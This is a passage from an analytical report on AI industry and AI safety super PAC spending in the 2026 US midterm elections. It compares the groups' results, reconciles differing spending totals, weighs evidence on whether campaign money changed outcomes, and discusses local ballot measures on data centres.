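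It is even weaker evidence because Lasher agreed with Bores on much of AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after the primary he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but the winner also supports it. Public First lost a candidate who would probably have made AI his main issue in Congress, which Lasher may not do.

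Nathan Calvin of Encode was more hopeful in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him close to winning. The attacks probably made Bores better known, but his supporters were soon spending millions on him too, so nobody can tell from the final vote how much each helped him.

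On the same day as the primary, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for Utah's state Senate. The White House had pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency, and he had campaigned against money from AI super PACs.

### The general election

Leading the Future spent much more cautiously after New York. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected, and the network's main committee reported no new donations from July to September. The network put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the House bill that would require a kill switch for AI.

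| Group | What it did in the general election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Republicans in three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina | All three lost |
| Leading the Future | Supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida | He won |
| Public First | Supported four Democrats, in California, Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania | All four won |
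| Public First | Supported five Republicans, in Alabama, Florida, Nebraska and Texas | Only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez of California | All five lost |

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, was one of the winning Democrats backed by Public First and will represent San Francisco in the House. In October the network gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. His election is the clearest case of advocates helping to elect an ally who is likely to write AI bills in Congress, though he might have won without their help.

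In Florida's 25th district, the two networks supported opposing candidates. Contrary to the usual pattern, Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future supported, beat Scott Singer, a Republican supported by Public First.

### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI money in the midterms range from $48 million to $79 million. Most are based on political committees' filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but they cover different committees and periods.

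Transformer's database covers a selected list of committees with known ties to the AI industry, according to *About This Tracker*. It separates independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without the candidate's involvement, from transfers between committees. Molly White's tracker uses its own list, and in mid-August it showed $55.5 million spent on federal races (Jenkins, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026). *The AI Election* (2026), by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, instead counted advertising that mentioned technology companies or AI, whoever paid for it.

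| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, to mid-October |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $72.3 million | Gage, from Transformer's tracker | Independent expenditures by AI-focused super PACs, to 6 November |
| $79 million | Stan, from Molly White's tracker | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races |
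| $60 million | Tech Oversight | Estimated cost of ads on AI and technology companies in federal and governors' races |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count much of the money several times. Transfers between committees also cause double counting. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after it moved $20 million to its two party arms. Citation Needed gives about $51 million for all three committees, which is almost exactly the sum of those amounts.

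Groups also announce larger totals than their filings show. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed later found $75.8 million in the filings of its three super PACs. Some of the rest may have gone to the network's non-profit, which does not have to disclose its donors. Figures for single races can differ too. FEC records show that the network spent $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, while the press reported $4.8 million.

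The $72.3 million total is the most useful for comparing the two sides because it covers one kind of spending, counted the same way for every group. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of it, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. The size of the industry network's fund had frightened many advocates, but the network's opponents spent about 60% more. The network finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent.

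### Did the money change the results?

There are good reasons not to credit the populist groups' money for their seemingly impressive record. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Senate seats. Kansas elected a Democratic senator for the first time since 1932. Many Republicans in close races would have lost whatever Tomorrow Together did.

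The two groups' 11 targets were only ten people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of the nine already had an 85% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time (0.85⁹) without the groups' involvement. But in a wave year the same national mood affects all the races, so the true figure would be higher.

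Public First's results suggest the same thing. The network used the same money and much the same methods for both parties, yet the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. A candidate's party predicted the result far better than the network's support did.

The exception is Gomez, the Democrat whom Guardrails opposed. His defeat is the group's best evidence that its attacks worked, because a wave against Republicans cannot explain it. But this is only one race, and he may have lost for local reasons.

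A better test would compare each result with a forecast made before the group began spending, and then with similar races where it spent nothing:

effect of spending = (result − forecast in targeted races) − (result − forecast in similar races without the spending)

For example, a targeted Republican might get 46% of the vote when forecasters expected 49%. If Republicans in similar districts fell 2.5 points short of their forecasts, the spending took away at most about half a point. Groups could learn more by choosing at random which areas see their ads, though few are willing to withhold ads from some voters in a close race.

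Candidates who spend more tend to win, but donors also prefer candidates who look likely to win. Steven Levitt (1994) accounted for this by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their personal qualities stayed roughly the same. He found that spending had an extremely small effect on the result, whichever candidate spent the money.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Contact did change votes in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party. It also worked in rare cases where a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign took great care to find persuadable voters. Attacks on a candidate's position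 on AI might be such a case, but only if voters cared about that position.

Television advertising may do more. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) studied advertising in American elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that it won votes, with larger effects in less prominent races than in presidential ones. This suggests that money matters most in primaries and little-known races, and least in a close Senate race that is already full of advertising. The race in New York's 12th district was one where money could matter, but heavy spending on both sides probably cancelled out much of the effect.

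Spending on candidates who are certain to win cannot change who sits in Congress, but it may help the spender get meetings with them. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials met the attendees three to four times as often when the offices were told that they were donors. The experiment concerned donors to campaigns, not super PACs, but the hope of similar access may explain why Leading the Future favoured safe seats.

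Politicians' beliefs about the results can matter even if the money changed no votes. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails, told Curi that the test was whether people saw industry money as a central reason candidates lost. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, published two days after the election, Spicer (2026) urged his party to write Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. Sean Spicer was Trump's first press secretary, so his article is a sign that some Republicans drew the lesson Thomas wanted. But it is only one opinion article, and the law he proposed is much weaker than the bills that safety advocates support.

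### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. The industry lost 40 of them. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes examples from Semafor. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centres into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that want tax breaks. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

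These votes are better evidence of public anger than the congressional results, because people voted on data centres directly and could not just follow their party. But almost half of the measures were in Ohio, and a local measure usually reaches the ballot because residents already object to something, so the votes do not show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way.

The anger probably also affected races for Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits it with helping Democrats win. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline", even though Leading the Future spent millions on Graham. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more people named other issues, including corruption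 and the cost of living.

That question combined AI and data centres, so a voter who fears a higher electricity bill and a voter who fears losing control of advanced AI would both count towards the 56%. The difference between those two concerns is the distinction that matters most to AI safety advocates. Earlier in the year, a Blue Rose Research survey found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

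Democratic advertising mostly addressed the first kind of voter. Tech Oversight found ads about technology companies in 136 federal and governors' races, whereas Democrats and their allies had run only two such ads from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* likewise describes voters who wanted candidates to protect their jobs, homes and time.

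A politician can satisfy these voters without regulating frontier models. Congress could make data centre owners pay for new power lines, and a town can refuse a building permit. Neither measure would require a company to test a model before release. Local bans might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but companies can build elsewhere. Daniel Schiff found that Congress followed public attention to AI only on its economic side, which is another reason to expect laws on electricity first.

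Still, the anger could help advocates indirectly. A member of Congress who won by attacking technology companies has less reason to fear their money and can support safety rules without looking inconsistent. Some candidates linked the anger to AI safety themselves. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself, and he defeated his Republican opponent.

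Once the new Congress meets, advocates can check whether anger about data centres is turning into support for AI safety rules. If it is, members who campaigned on the issue should co-sponsor the pending bills on frontier models more often than other members of their party. A survey could also ask voters in places like Edgewater about compulsory testing of AI models, separately from questions about land and power.

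### Does concentrated money scare politicians away?

Anton Leicht warned in the summer that political spending on AI safety could damage the cause. Employees of AI companies were about to become very rich as their employers went public, and many would want to spend on politics, but only a few organisations were ready to take their money. Leicht expected heavy spending through so few organisations to provoke counter-spending, and he thought opponents could cancel it out with much smaller sums. He also expected every race where the money was spent to become a fight about AI, which would lead cautious politicians to avoid the subject. According to Leicht, congressional leaders were already encouraging members not to take a position.

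His remedy was to create many separate groups with different politics, including some that a Republican or a pro-technology Democrat could work with. Opponents would then find it harder to portray AI safety as the project of one small circle.

One reply is that a single well-funded strategy achieves more than many small ones. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and doubt that any Democrat can succeed against unions, child-safety groups and industry all at once, so they want advocates to join the existing coalition and put all their money behind it. Leicht takes this argument seriously, but thinks extra money adds little once politicians have a message that works and a reason to keep using it.

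Another reply is that advocates had to oppose Leading the Future. If it had driven Bores out of politics without opposition, it might have gained the reputation that Fairshake gained by defeating Sherrod Brown. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates from both parties, told Curi that he got involved because politicians might feel unable to speak while a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group threatened them. On this view, the money spent supporting Bores protected other candidates even though he lost.

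Events after June went better for advocates than Leicht feared. The two main networks had no second fight on the scale of New York's, and Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. More than 130 campaigns ran ads about technology companies, so candidates did not usually stay silent. But most of those ads avoided the risks that safety advocates worry about most, which is partly what Leicht predicted.

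His concern about narrowness also remains. The groups that did best in November worked almost entirely against Republicans, and most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost. Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, so gaining seven and losing none would give them 54. Even then, an AI bill would need six Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Some Democrats also warned that Guardrails' attacks on members like Gomez could help Republicans.

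### Money from Anthropic and its staff

Public First's critics object that a company should not pay for a campaign about how the government regulates it. Citation Needed mentions a suspicion that Anthropic favours policies that would help its own business. The money also gives opponents something easy to attack. On the night he beat Bores, Lasher told supporters that he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the two big AI companies. He treated Anthropic and OpenAI as equivalent, though the side Anthropic funded had spent its money supporting Bores, whose AI safety law Lasher had co-sponsored.

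Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's non-profit from spending the company's gift on elections. But a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns, and can make the funding harder to trace. Early in the campaign, the post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* pointed out that Public First's super PACs had spent $3.48 million without publicly disclosing its source.

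Donations from employees are not a reliable guide to company policy, because staff do not always agree with their employers. OpenAI's president was a leading donor to Leading the Future, while some of OpenAI's researchers gave money to the other side and helped persuade him to cancel his second gift. But many employees own shares, so they could gain from rules that favour their employer.

Defenders can also argue that refusing the money would have left Leading the Future, the industry's other network, almost unopposed. That argument was strong when Leading the Future started with $100 million. It was weaker by November, when the network had spent less than its opponents and all three Republicans it supported in competitive races had lost.

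Guardrails has this problem too, because AI industry employees fund it along with unions. Few people outside the industry both care about frontier models and have millions of dollars to spend on the issue. Advocates who accept industry money can at least disclose it promptly, seek other large donors and say publicly where they disagree with the company funding them. Public First would show its independence most convincingly by supporting a candidate whose main proposal Anthropic opposes.
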